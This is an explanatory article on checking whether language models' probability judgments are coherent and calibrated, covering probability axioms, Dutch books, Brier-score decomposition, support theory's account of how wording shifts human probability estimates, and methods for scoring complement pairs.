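# Testing language models' probability judgments for coherence: complements, unpacked descriptions and Dutch books

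## What it means for a model's probabilities to be coherent or calibrated

Language models generate text by predicting which words come next. People now also use them to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a claim is to be true, a patient to recover or a party to win an election. A probability judgment is the number that a person or a model gives, or implies, in answer to such a question. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, note that forecasting systems based on language models now compete with expert human forecasters. They also note that users typically ask these systems each question separately, and that the answers to related questions often contradict one another. A coherence test checks for such contradictions. The tester needs to know how the questions are logically connected, but not what happened.

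### One event, several questions

Suppose a central bank is about to decide on its interest rate. Someone asks a model five questions about the decision, each in a fresh conversation, and gets the following hypothetical answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| The event: will the bank change its rate? | 0.40 |
| Its negation: will the bank leave its rate unchanged? | 0.70 |
| A list of its parts: will the bank either raise or cut its rate? | 0.45 |
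| One part alone: will the bank raise its rate? | 0.15 |
| The other part alone: will the bank cut its rate? | 0.35 |

The numbers cannot all be right, although each looks reasonable by itself. The rate either changes or stays the same, so the top two answers should sum to one, but they sum to 1.10. "Raise or cut" describes the same event as "change", so those answers should be equal, but they are 0.45 and 0.40. The bank cannot raise and cut in one decision, so the answers for a raise and a cut should add up to the 0.40 given for a change, but they add up to 0.50. Raising, cutting and holding form a partition, a set of events of which exactly one must occur. Their probabilities should sum to one, but they sum to 1.20.

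A framing is one of several descriptions of the same event, or of an event and its complement. Changing the framing should not change the implied probability, but it does change people's judgments. Support theory, a psychological account of judged probability, tries to explain the regular patterns in these changes. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested models with almost the same design as the bank example. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. They also asked which label applied, making ten questions per item. Checking whether the ten answers fit together doesn't require knowing the correct label.

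### The axioms, and coherence

The relations in the bank example all come from a short list of axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets them out, Ω is the set of all possible outcomes, an event is a subset of Ω, and a probability function P gives every event a number such that:

- P(A) ≥ 0: no event has a negative probability.
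- P(Ω) = 1: it is certain that some possible outcome occurs.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both occur.

A and not-A exclude each other and together cover Ω, so P(A) + P(not-A) must equal 1, a requirement called complementarity. Applying the addition rule repeatedly shows that the probabilities of the events in any finite partition of Ω must also sum to 1.

"Change" and "raise or cut" must have the same probability because P assigns numbers to events and the two phrases describe the same event. Showing this doesn't require adding any probabilities. Some versions of the axioms assign probabilities to sentences instead, and there the equality takes a short proof. If A and B are logically equivalent, then A and not-B are incompatible and one of them must be true, so P(A) + P(not-B) = 1. But P(B) + P(not-B) = 1 as well, so P(A) = P(B). The proof applies only if the two sentences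 are equivalent, which the person writing the questions has to ensure.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) expresses this with a matrix M, which has a row for each event and a column for each of the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish. An entry is 1 if the outcome belongs to the event and 0 otherwise. The stated probabilities p are coherent exactly when p = Mπ for some list π of non-negative numbers that sum to one. In the bank example, π lists the probabilities of raise, cut and hold. The answers 0.15 for raise and 0.35 for cut force hold to be 0.50, so a change must also have probability 0.50, however the question describes it. Setting the other three answers to 0.50 would therefore make the set coherent. Keeping the first answer, 0.40,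 and changing the other four to fit π = (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) would also work, and the probability axioms do not favour either repair.

The word "coherent" comes from Bruno de Finetti. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he applied it to degrees of belief that allow no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit whatever happens. For a finite set of events, the two definitions agree. Under both, coherence depends on which questions are asked. A single answer of 0.40 or 0.90 is coherent on its own, and a contradiction can appear only when a related question is also answered.

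### Where the number comes from

A researcher has to choose a readout, which is a way of getting a probability from a model, and three are common. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates them with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

The researcher can ask how confident the model is and take the number it writes, say 75%. Or the researcher can ask a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 of the replies name Fincher, the readout is 95%. This works because a model normally picks its words at random, with some more likely than others, so its replies vary. The remaining option is to ask whether the claim is true or false and read the probability the model assigns to the token "True" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation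 in Large Language Models*, divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", because other tokens also receive some of the probability.

These readouts may disagree, and a model may have no single probability for an event. Li and colleagues compared two readouts of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The probabilities of "yes" for the two statements in a pair should sum to 1. On average, they summed to about 0.74 with token probabilities and about 1.05 with written numbers, so the model gave "yes" too little probability under the first readout and slightly too much under the second.

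The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five models and four sets of questions. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This score averages over the answer's tokens, so it probably reflects how expected the wording is as well as how likely the fact is. Even so, the score differed about fivefold for the same answers, which makes it hard to treat either number as the model's single probability.

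Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, meaning degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that current readouts might fail to reveal credences even if models have them. Matta and colleagues conclude that an incoherent set of test readings shows that either the underlying beliefs are incoherent or the readout measures them inaccurately, but doesn't by itself show which. Coherence is best treated as a property of a model's responses under a stated readout, as Andrews and Sarkar treat it. Knowing whether the responses are coherent may be enough for someone about to act on them.

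Some readouts also satisfy part of the axioms automatically. Dividing the weights of "True" and "False" by their total makes the two numbers sum to one, and the shares of a hundred replies always sum to one. The model's answers to *separate* questions may still be inconsistent with each other.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, and calibrated if they match how often events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The most common overall measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

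Suppose three forecasters each judge the same ten unrelated events. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the last five.

| Forecaster | Events 1–5 | Events 6–10 | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

A is calibrated, since four of the five events at 0.8 happened and one of the five at 0.2. B is calibrated too: five of the ten events at 0.5 happened. C is not, because events at 0.6 happened 80% of the time. Yet C has a better Brier score than B. (Ten events are of course far too few to establish anyone's calibration; the numbers only show the arithmetic.)

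The reason is that the Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this in a few lines. Take a group of events that all received the forecast p, and let q be the fraction that happened. The group's average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is miscalibration. Averaged over all groups, the remainder q(1 − q) equals ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall fraction of events that happened, minus the average of (q − ȳ)². So

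Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

where discrimination is the average of (q − ȳ)² and uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), here 0.25 for everyone. C loses 0.04 for miscalibration and gains 0.09 for sorting the events well. B, who only ever states the base rate, gains and loses nothing.

The difference also matters for real classifiers. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that earlier work had praised for its low calibration error. On one standard image dataset, the method cut miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 (both times 100), but the Brier score rose from 0.781 to 1.832 and the share of wrong classifications more than doubled. The method adjusts each class's probability separately and then skips the step that makes the probabilities sum to one. So the probabilities with the lowest calibration error in the comparison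 did not form a distribution. Resin adds that they do count as miscalibrated under a stricter definition, which applies to all the class probabilities together.

Neither calibration nor coherence guarantees the other. Suppose forecaster A also gives each of the ten negations a probability of 0.5. Five of the ten negations come true, so these answers are calibrated, and so are all twenty answers together. But they are incoherent, because the probabilities of each event and its negation sum to 1.3 or 0.7 instead of 1. Conversely, Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one precise outcome, such as every stock price rising by exactly 150%, is coherent but will be badly wrong.

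### Why test without outcomes

A coherence test is useful even if accuracy is what matters in the end, because it can be scored before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the ideal way to measure accuracy as asking about open questions, waiting, and scoring the answers, which can take months or years. Decision-makers often care most about long-range questions, and by the time these resolve the model is obsolete. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has already used these checks to compare a model before and after training it to forecast. Training reduced most kinds of inconsistency but worsened results on the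 negation check.

The usual shortcut is backtesting, in which researchers ask about past events as if they were still in the future. A model may then recall the answer. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) note in *Hindcast* that a model asked today who will win the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty. *Reading or Remembering* (2026) raises the same worry about central bank statements. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 may remember that inflation rose, so it need not infer the coming rise from a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve.

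Such contamination is hard to measure from scores alone. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions that all resolved after the models' training data ended. Four of the five still failed the standard contamination check, because models legitimately know more about periods close to that date. Partial leakage also has a disproportionate effect on scores. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the distance to the true outcome, the error is multiplied by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)². When w is one half, the Brier score improves by 75% of what full memorization would give.

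Coherence checks don't require waiting for outcomes, but contamination can still inflate their results. A model that has memorized an outcome can answer 1 for the event and 0 for its negation, and Andrews and Sarkar observe that their measure of incoherence would then be zero. It is safer to run the checks on events that have not yet happened, for which probabilities cannot yet be scored against outcomes.

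The usefulness of such a check depends on two further questions. The first is whether it exposes distortions caused by framing or mostly picks up random variation and badly written questions. The second is whether incoherence indicates miscalibration, in which case clashing answers help a user judge how far to trust them. An experiment in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) bears on both. Potash gave seven current models related questions in separate calls, some in three different wordings. Every question had an exactly computable answer, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy independently.

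## Support theory and why people's probabilities depend on descriptions

The leading explanation for framing effects in people's probability judgments comes from *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), which proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. According to the theory, a person's answers can depend heavily on wording even when they pass every complement check.

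### Support and the basic equation

Support theory calls a description of an event a hypothesis, and several hypotheses can describe the same event. *A theory of belief* (Narens, 2003) gives the example of rolling two dice, where "the sum is 3" and "the product is 2" both mean that one die shows 1 and the other 2. An explicit hypothesis lists its parts, as in "Ann majors in a biological science or a physical science". An implicit, or packed, hypothesis describes the same event without listing its parts, as in "Ann majors in a natural science". Unpacking replaces the packed description with the list.

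Support, written s(A), is the strength of the evidence a person sees for hypothesis A. Narens's *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space* quotes examples of several kinds of evidence. People may judge how likely a homicide is from recorded frequencies, whether Bill is an accountant by comparing his personality with their stereotype of accountants, and the chance of an oil spill by how easily similar accidents come to mind. Support can also come from an argument, for example that a guilty defendant would not have reported the crime.

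The person compares A with an alternative B, knowing that exactly one of the two holds. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

P(A, B) is the judged probability that A rather than B holds, not the probability that both occur. This judgment depends only on the ratio of the supports, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The theory adds an assumption about unpacking. If A is a packed description of an event, and B and C are parts that exclude each other and together make up the same event, then

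s(A) ≤ s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C).

Support theory assumes that a packed description gets at most the combined support of its parts. This assumption rests on the difference between recognizing and recalling. For example, people know that the biological and physical sciences are separate categories, but may be unable to name all the disciplines in either.

### What follows from the equation

Swapping the two hypotheses gives P(B, A) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)). This fraction has the same denominator as P(A, B), so the two judgments sum to one. This property, complementarity, holds even if the supports are badly wrong, provided A and B keep the same supports when they swap places.

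Unpacking a hypothesis, or listing its parts, can raise its support s but never lower it. If the alternative's support d stays fixed, the hypothesis's probability, s / (s + d), rises with s. Unpacking the alternative instead raises d, which can only lower that probability.

Suppose someone judges whether a death had a natural or unnatural cause. In this invented example, "natural causes" has support 60 and "unnatural causes" has support 40. The separate supports for heart disease, cancer and another natural cause are 30, 22 and 20, which add up to 72.

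| Description of the same event | Its support | Support for "unnatural causes" | Probability of the event | Probability of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause | 72 | 40 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Both pairs sum to one, although the probability of a natural death has risen from 0.60 to 0.64. If listing accidents, homicides and so on raised the support for unnatural causes from 40 to 50, the probability of the packed "natural causes" would fall to 60/110, or 0.55, and that of its complement would rise to 0.45. A tester who checked only complement pairs would find nothing wrong with these answers.

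The distortion grows when people judge each part of a partition on its own. Someone asked only about heart disease compares it with everything else, packed into "not heart disease". Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, represent the effect of this packing by a weight w, the fraction of the parts' total support that survives when they are packed together. In the example, "natural causes" keeps 60 of 72, so w is 5/6. Applying the same weight to every packed alternative gives these judgments:

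- Heart disease: 30 / (30 + 5/6 × 82) = 0.305
- Cancer: 22 / (22 + 5/6 × 90) = 0.227
- Another natural cause: 20 / (20 + 5/6 × 92) = 0.207
- Unnatural causes: 40 / (40 + 5/6 × 72) = 0.400

The four probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.139. The three natural causes sum to 0.739, while "natural causes" as a single question gets 0.60. Each probability still sums to 1 with that of its own complement, for example 0.305 for heart disease and 0.695 for "not heart disease". The excess arises because each cause gets a higher probability when its alternatives are packed together. If w were 1, all four fractions would have the same denominator, 112, and would sum to 1.

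Researchers cannot observe support directly, but they can test the equation's consequences. The equation implies that the odds of A against B, P(A, B) / P(B, A), equal s(A) / s(B). So for suitable hypotheses, the odds of A against B times the odds of C against D must equal the odds of A against D times the odds of C against B, since both products equal s(A)s(C) / (s(B)s(D)). Tversky and Koehler proved that judgments fit their theory if and only if they satisfy this product rule, complementarity, the unpacking inequality and a related condition on proportions. Later experiments challenged two of these conditions, complementarity and the unpacking inequality.

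### Doctors, traders, lawyers and bookmakers

In the standard demonstration, Tversky and Koehler found that people's separate probabilities for death from heart disease, cancer and some other natural cause summed to more than their probability for death from natural causes. This is subadditivity, in which people give a whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts separately. The effect was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

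People who make such judgments professionally show this effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University a description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half received a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease before "none of the above".

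"None of the above" in the short list covers the same possibilities as the last four entries in the long one, but it received 50% on average, while those four entries together received 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% in the short list to 16% in the long one. The researchers had told all the doctors that the probabilities should add to 100%, so a doctor could answer either list coherently. Only a comparison of the two lists shows the disagreement about which disease the patient probably has.

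In another experiment, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes that together covered every possibility. The average judgments were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for surviving that stay but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. They sum to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%.

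To test whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. Such a bias should have pushed this total above 100% too, but the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The comparison is not perfect, because experienced physicians, not students, judged the four outcomes.

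Other professional groups show the same contrast. Narens describes two experiments. In one, Fox, Rogers and Tversky asked professional option traders about the future price of Microsoft shares. In the other, Fox and Birke asked 200 practising attorneys how Paula Jones's lawsuit against President Clinton would end.

| People judging | Subject | Total for two complementary events | Total for a finer partition |
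|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students; physicians | Survival after a heart attack | 0.99 | 1.64 (four outcomes) |
| Option traders | Price of Microsoft shares | 0.98 | 1.50 (four intervals) |
| Attorneys | End of the Jones lawsuit | 0.95 | 1.49 (five outcomes) |

Each attorney judged the probability of a single event. The median was 0.20 for a judicial verdict and 0.75 for an outcome other than a verdict. But the medians for the four ways of ending without a verdict were 0.85 for a settlement, 0.25 for a dismissal, 0.19 for Jones withdrawing the claim and zero for immunity, which add up to 1.29. The median for a settlement alone was higher than the median for the whole category that contains it. Because different attorneys gave these answers, each attorney may have been coherent, and medians need not add up exactly even when individuals are coherent. Neither point easily explains why the medians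 for a verdict and the four other outcomes total 1.49, when those for a verdict and any other outcome total 0.95.

Ayton (1997), in *How to Be Incoherent and Seductive*, looked for the effect in the odds that British bookmakers quote to the public. A bet that returns $4 in total for every $1 staked implies a probability of 0.25. Ayton's evidence from football odds favoured support theory when bookmakers offered the parts of a bet separately. William Hill's odds for the 2014 World Cup final give a later example of such differences. The implied probabilities for a German win, a draw and an Argentine win summed to 1.037, while those for the possible exact scores summed to 1.265.

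Bookmakers set odds to make a profit, so these totals are not sincere probability judgments. The excess over one is the bookmaker's margin, which may be larger on exact scores because bettors like the chance of a big payout. The odds are still consistent with customers overrating finely described outcomes. They also show that a bookmaker can profit from setting incoherent prices, because a bettor who backed every score would be sure to lose.

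### Forgotten cases and salient ones

Support theory offers two explanations for why a packed description gets less support than an unpacked one. Listing the possibilities can remind people of some they would have overlooked. It can also make the possibilities more salient, so people give them more weight even if they had not forgotten them.

The medical experiments help to separate the effect of reminding people of a possibility from the effect of drawing their attention to it. A doctor who reads "none of the above" may not think of appendicitis until the longer list names it. Forgetting can hardly explain the heart attack case, because everyone knows that a patient may live for less than a year or for more than ten. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that the question there drew attention to one part of a continuous range more than to the rest.

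Salience also affected people's decisions. The same researchers described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. In one version, they wrote that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". In the other, they also mentioned four more serious conditions, among them bleeding around the brain and an infection inside the skull. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

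When a researcher asks about one particular outcome, participants might reasonably infer that the researcher has grounds for thinking it likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this inference may contribute to the effect but give three reasons why it cannot fully explain it. First, it should also inflate judgments of complementary pairs, but these summed to about 100%. Second, the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Third, in earlier, non-medical experiments, the effect persisted when participants knew that the hypothesis had been chosen at random. Random noise in the judgments is another possible explanation, which these arguments do not address.

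How much support packing removes seems to depend on the evidence for the hypothesis in question. Take an election in which a popular incumbent faces three challengers. Asked about the incumbent, people may think of reasons why the incumbent could lose, such as a scandal, without considering what each challenger has going for them. Asked about the weakest challenger, they are more likely to think of each stronger candidate in turn. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier model by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky that captures this with

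w = 1 − β s(A), where β > 0.

The stronger the hypothesis under judgment, the more its packed alternative is discounted. This predicts that evidence increasing support for every hypothesis in the same proportion will raise the sum of their probabilities. Suppose there are five murder suspects, each with support 1, and β is 0.1. Then w is 0.9, each suspect gets 1 / (1 + 0.9 × 4) = 0.217, and the five probabilities sum to 1.09. If new evidence doubles the support for every suspect, the ratios between suspects stay the same, but w falls to 0.8, each suspect gets 2 / (2 + 0.8 × 8) = 0.238, and the total rises to 1.19.

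Koehler, Brenner and Tversky observed this pattern in an experiment with five suspects. The probabilities of guilt summed to more when the case description implicated all the suspects strongly than when it implicated them weakly, so more evidence made people's answers less coherent. Brenner and Koehler then ran four experiments in which they estimated a separate weight for each component of the packed alternative. These weights depended on both the component and the alternative that contained it, so a single discount such as the 5/6 in the natural-causes example is only an approximation.

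### A list is also less than the sum of its parts

The 1994 theory assumes that an explicit list has exactly the summed support of its parts. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky dropped that assumption in 1997, after finding cases in which people judged "B or C" less probable than the sum of separate judgments of B and C. Their revised condition, as Narens states it, is

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C),

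where A is packed and the judge recognizes that B and C together make up A. The left-hand inequality is implicit subadditivity: a packed description gets no more support than a list. The right-hand one is explicit subadditivity: a list that people judge as a whole gets no more support than its parts get separately.

In the natural-causes example, the list's support can now lie between 60 and 72. If it is 66, the list's probability is 66/106, or 0.62, which is between the 0.60 for the packed description and the 0.64 for the list under the original theory. The basic equation is unchanged, so the probabilities of complementary hypotheses still sum to one.

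Anchoring can explain why people judge a list of causes less probable than the sum of the probabilities they give each cause separately. They may start from the probability of one cause and adjust upwards too little for the others. They may also repack the list, thinking of heart disease, cancer and the rest simply as natural causes. Forgetting the causes can't explain the gap, because the list names them.

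To test for implicit subadditivity, you compare the probability given to "natural causes" with the probability given to the list. To test for explicit subadditivity, you also ask about each part separately and compare the sum of those answers with the probability given to the list. An experiment that compares only the packed description with the sum of the parts, as the cause-of-death study does, measures the two effects combined and can't separate them.

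Narens describes explicit subadditivity, and the combined gap between a packed description and the sum of its parts, as large and robust, but calls the evidence for implicit subadditivity much weaker. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky themselves predicted implicit subadditivity in three problems and found it in two. In one, people gave a higher probability to a criminal trial ending in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to it "not resulting in a guilty verdict". In the other, they rated homicide by "an acquaintance or a stranger" as more probable than plain "homicide". People easily overlook the possibility of a hung jury, and a description that lists only possibilities they already have in mind may not raise their estimates much.

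### Lists that lower the judgment

Listing examples in a description can lower its judged probability, which neither version of support theory allows. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) compared lists of typical and atypical examples of a category. Typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, but atypical ones lowered it, an effect called superadditivity. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

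The 2001 experiment by Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski helps to explain why. They gave 162 students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah hated "some types of pets", the packed description, as opposed to loving all pets. A second group judged a version that named a likely object of dislike, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third judged one that named an unlikely object, "horses or some other types of pets". Two further groups first studied a word list for a later memory test, with either the likely or the unlikely example on it, and then judged the packed description.

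| What participants saw | Mean judgment with the likely example | Mean judgment with the unlikely example |
|---|---|---|
| Example named in the question | 57.3 | 44.6 |
| Example only in the earlier word list | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| No example | 56.2 | 56.2 |

Only an unlikely example in the question clearly changed the average judgment, lowering it by about 12 points. When the same example was fresh in memory but not in the question, the judgment hardly changed. This is evidence that recall alone does not explain unpacking effects, at least for categories like these. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only seven usable items and the difference was less clear across items than across participants.

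Sloman and colleagues attribute such results to narrow interpretation. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai summarize this as the idea that people take a packed category to mean its typical members and an unpacked one to mean mainly the members it names. The named members can therefore replace the cases people would otherwise have thought of, instead of adding to them. Naming typical members leaves the judgment unchanged, because people were already thinking of them. Naming atypical members lowers the judgment if they have less support than the cases they replace, and raises it if they have more. Sloman and colleagues found evidence for all three predictions.

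Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that people sometimes average the support of the cases in a list instead of adding it, which could explain why naming an example can lower a judged probability. Suppose "some types of pets" has support 60, a named example has support 20, and the alternative has support 40. The packed description gets a probability of 60/100, or 0.60. Including the named example raises this to 80/120, or 0.67, if people add the two supports, but lowers it to 40/80, or 0.50, if they average them.

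Averaging would also explain a result from Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood. They described Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman, and found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", so adding a possibility made the hypothesis seem less likely. The effect disappeared when the question was about a randomly chosen American. Hadjichristidis and his co-authors propose that people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Linda, and add when they judge by frequency.

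Judged probabilities also depend on how varied the listed examples are. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked Italian participants how likely it was that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Others read a more diverse list, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". Pilot studies had matched the cities in the two lists for typicality and support. Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, descriptions with diverse examples received higher probabilities overall than those with similar examples. In a small first experiment with 86 people, the average for packed descriptions fell between the two. Researchers could therefore find subadditivity if they compared the packed description with the diverse list, but superadditivity if they used the similar one.

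These results may reflect a misunderstanding of the question rather than incoherence. Someone who sees three Eastern European capitals may think the question is about Eastern Europe, and a lower answer would then be correct for the question as they understood it. To reduce this risk, the researchers stated the alternative in full: "as opposed to not travelling to any European city". The pets questions also stated the alternative. Without such a statement, a gap between the answers to a packed question and a list may only show that people took them to be about different events.

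### Pairs that do not sum to one

Support theory's other prediction, that complementary judgments sum to one, also has exceptions. Narens describes experiments by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, published in 1999, that used extremely hard general knowledge questions. One group of participants was told that gasoline and alcohol freeze at different temperatures and judged the probability that gasoline's freezing point was higher. Another group judged the probability that alcohol's freezing point was higher. Across all such pairs of questions, the two groups' answers typically summed to about 0.90.

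The researchers proposed that people had little evidence for the hypothesis they were asked about and failed to notice that they had equally little for the other one. In a follow-up, the researchers spelled out both possibilities before asking about one, and the typical total rose to about 1.01. Naming the alternative was enough to restore complementarity, although participants could have worked out the alternative themselves.

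The basic equation cannot produce a total of 0.90, because it gives a hypothesis the same support whether it is the focus of the question or the alternative. Brenner and Rottenstreich proposed using two support functions:

P(A, B) = s_f(A) / (s_f(A) + s(B)),

where s_f is the support a hypothesis receives as the focus and s its support as the alternative. If the two are equal, this is ordinary support theory. Suppose instead that being the focus multiplies every hypothesis's support by a constant k. Writing a and b for the ordinary supports of A and B, the sum of the two judgments is

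ka / (ka + b) + kb / (kb + a) = 1 + ab(k² − 1) / ((ka + b)(kb + a)).

The two probabilities sum to more than one if k is above 1 and to less than one if k is below 1. With supports of 60 and 40, a k of 1.2 gives 0.643 and 0.444, a total of 1.087. A k of 0.8 gives 0.545 and 0.348, a total of 0.893. For two equally supported hypotheses the total simplifies to 2k / (k + 1), so the total of 0.90 in the freezing-point experiments would correspond to a k of about 0.82.

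Brenner and Rottenstreich found totals below one when people judged by the sizes of categories, and totals above one when they judged by similarity. They suggest that earlier researchers missed these departures from one because they asked such well-defined questions. A hypothesis such as "the share price will be above seventy dollars" is hard to picture differently as the focus and as the alternative.

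Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, tested another revision of the equation that treats the focus and the alternative differently. They used people's ratings of the evidence for and against a proposition to predict the probabilities that people gave, and the revised equation predicted these better than the original. In their experiments, some comparing different people and some comparing answers from the same person, the probabilities given to a proposition and its complement added up to more than one in some cases and less than one in others. People's judgments therefore often satisfy complementarity, but not always.

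Even when people's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses sum to one, this may be partly because they were asked for numbers. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000) argues that a person asked for a numerical probability has to divide a scale from 0 to 100 between the two hypotheses. Dividing the scale draws attention to the alternative and makes the person more likely to weigh the evidence for both equally. The two numbers can then sum to 100 even if the person's feelings of certainty about the hypotheses are not complementary.

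## Complement pairs: asking a question and its negation

Support theory predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its negation sum to one, and with some exceptions they do. Checking whether a language model's probabilities also sum to one is the simplest test of their coherence.

### Running the check

The tester first writes two questions so that the correct answer to exactly one of them is "yes". Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is entailment?" and "Is it true that the label is not entailment?" They avoided the shorter "Is the label not entailment?" because English speakers can take negative questions as leading. Both questions followed the same paragraph, which defined the three possible labels and stated that exactly one applied.

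Another way to write a complement is to name the opposite outcome. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, describe a sealed box holding one token, either red or blue, and ask about "the token is red" and "the token is blue". This avoids the word "not", but it works only if there is no third possibility. Exact complements are harder to write for real claims. Imel and Qi also wrote negations for 48 claims from fact-checking organizations, and some of these differ from the original in tense or modality. If the probabilities for such a pair don't sum to one, the difference in wording may be part of the reason.

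When the claim is negated, anything else in the prompt that refers to it has to change too. Imel and Qi's models played a participant who started with a probability and saw other participants' probabilities. A starting belief of 0.25 in "red" therefore became 0.75 in "blue", and another participant's 0.8 became 0.2. The factual evidence stayed the same.

The tester then asks the model each question in a new conversation. If the model's earlier answer of 0.40 for an event is in the same conversation, the model can subtract it from one and pass the check without judging the negation.

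If the two answers are p and q, the signed deviation is p + q − 1, so the first two answers in the bank example, 0.40 and 0.70, give +0.10. Three summaries over many pairs are useful: the average signed deviation, the average absolute deviation (which ignores the sign), and the share of pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5. Here are three invented models with four pairs each.

| Model | Answers to each pair | Mean signed deviation | Mean absolute deviation | Pairs on the same side of 0.5 |
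|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 and 0.55; 0.80 and 0.30; 0.30 and 0.80; 0.95 and 0.15 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 0.45 and 0.45; 0.70 and 0.20; 0.20 and 0.70; 0.85 and 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| C | 0.60 and 0.60; 0.40 and 0.40; 0.85 and 0.15; 0.20 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 of 4 |

Model A leans towards "yes" and model B towards "no". Model C has no overall lean, but its answers are scattered. All three have the same absolute deviation, so telling them apart requires the signed deviation.

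The same-side share is the fraction of pairs in which both answers fall on the same side of 0.5. It matters to anyone who acts on a threshold, because a system that accepts every claim rated above 0.5 would accept both the claim and its negation in such a pair, or reject both. The share depends on where the answers lie as well as on how far their total is from 1. Answers of 0.95 and 0.40 fall on opposite sides of 0.5 even though they add up to 1.35, while two answers of 0.51 fall on the same side with a total of only 1.02.

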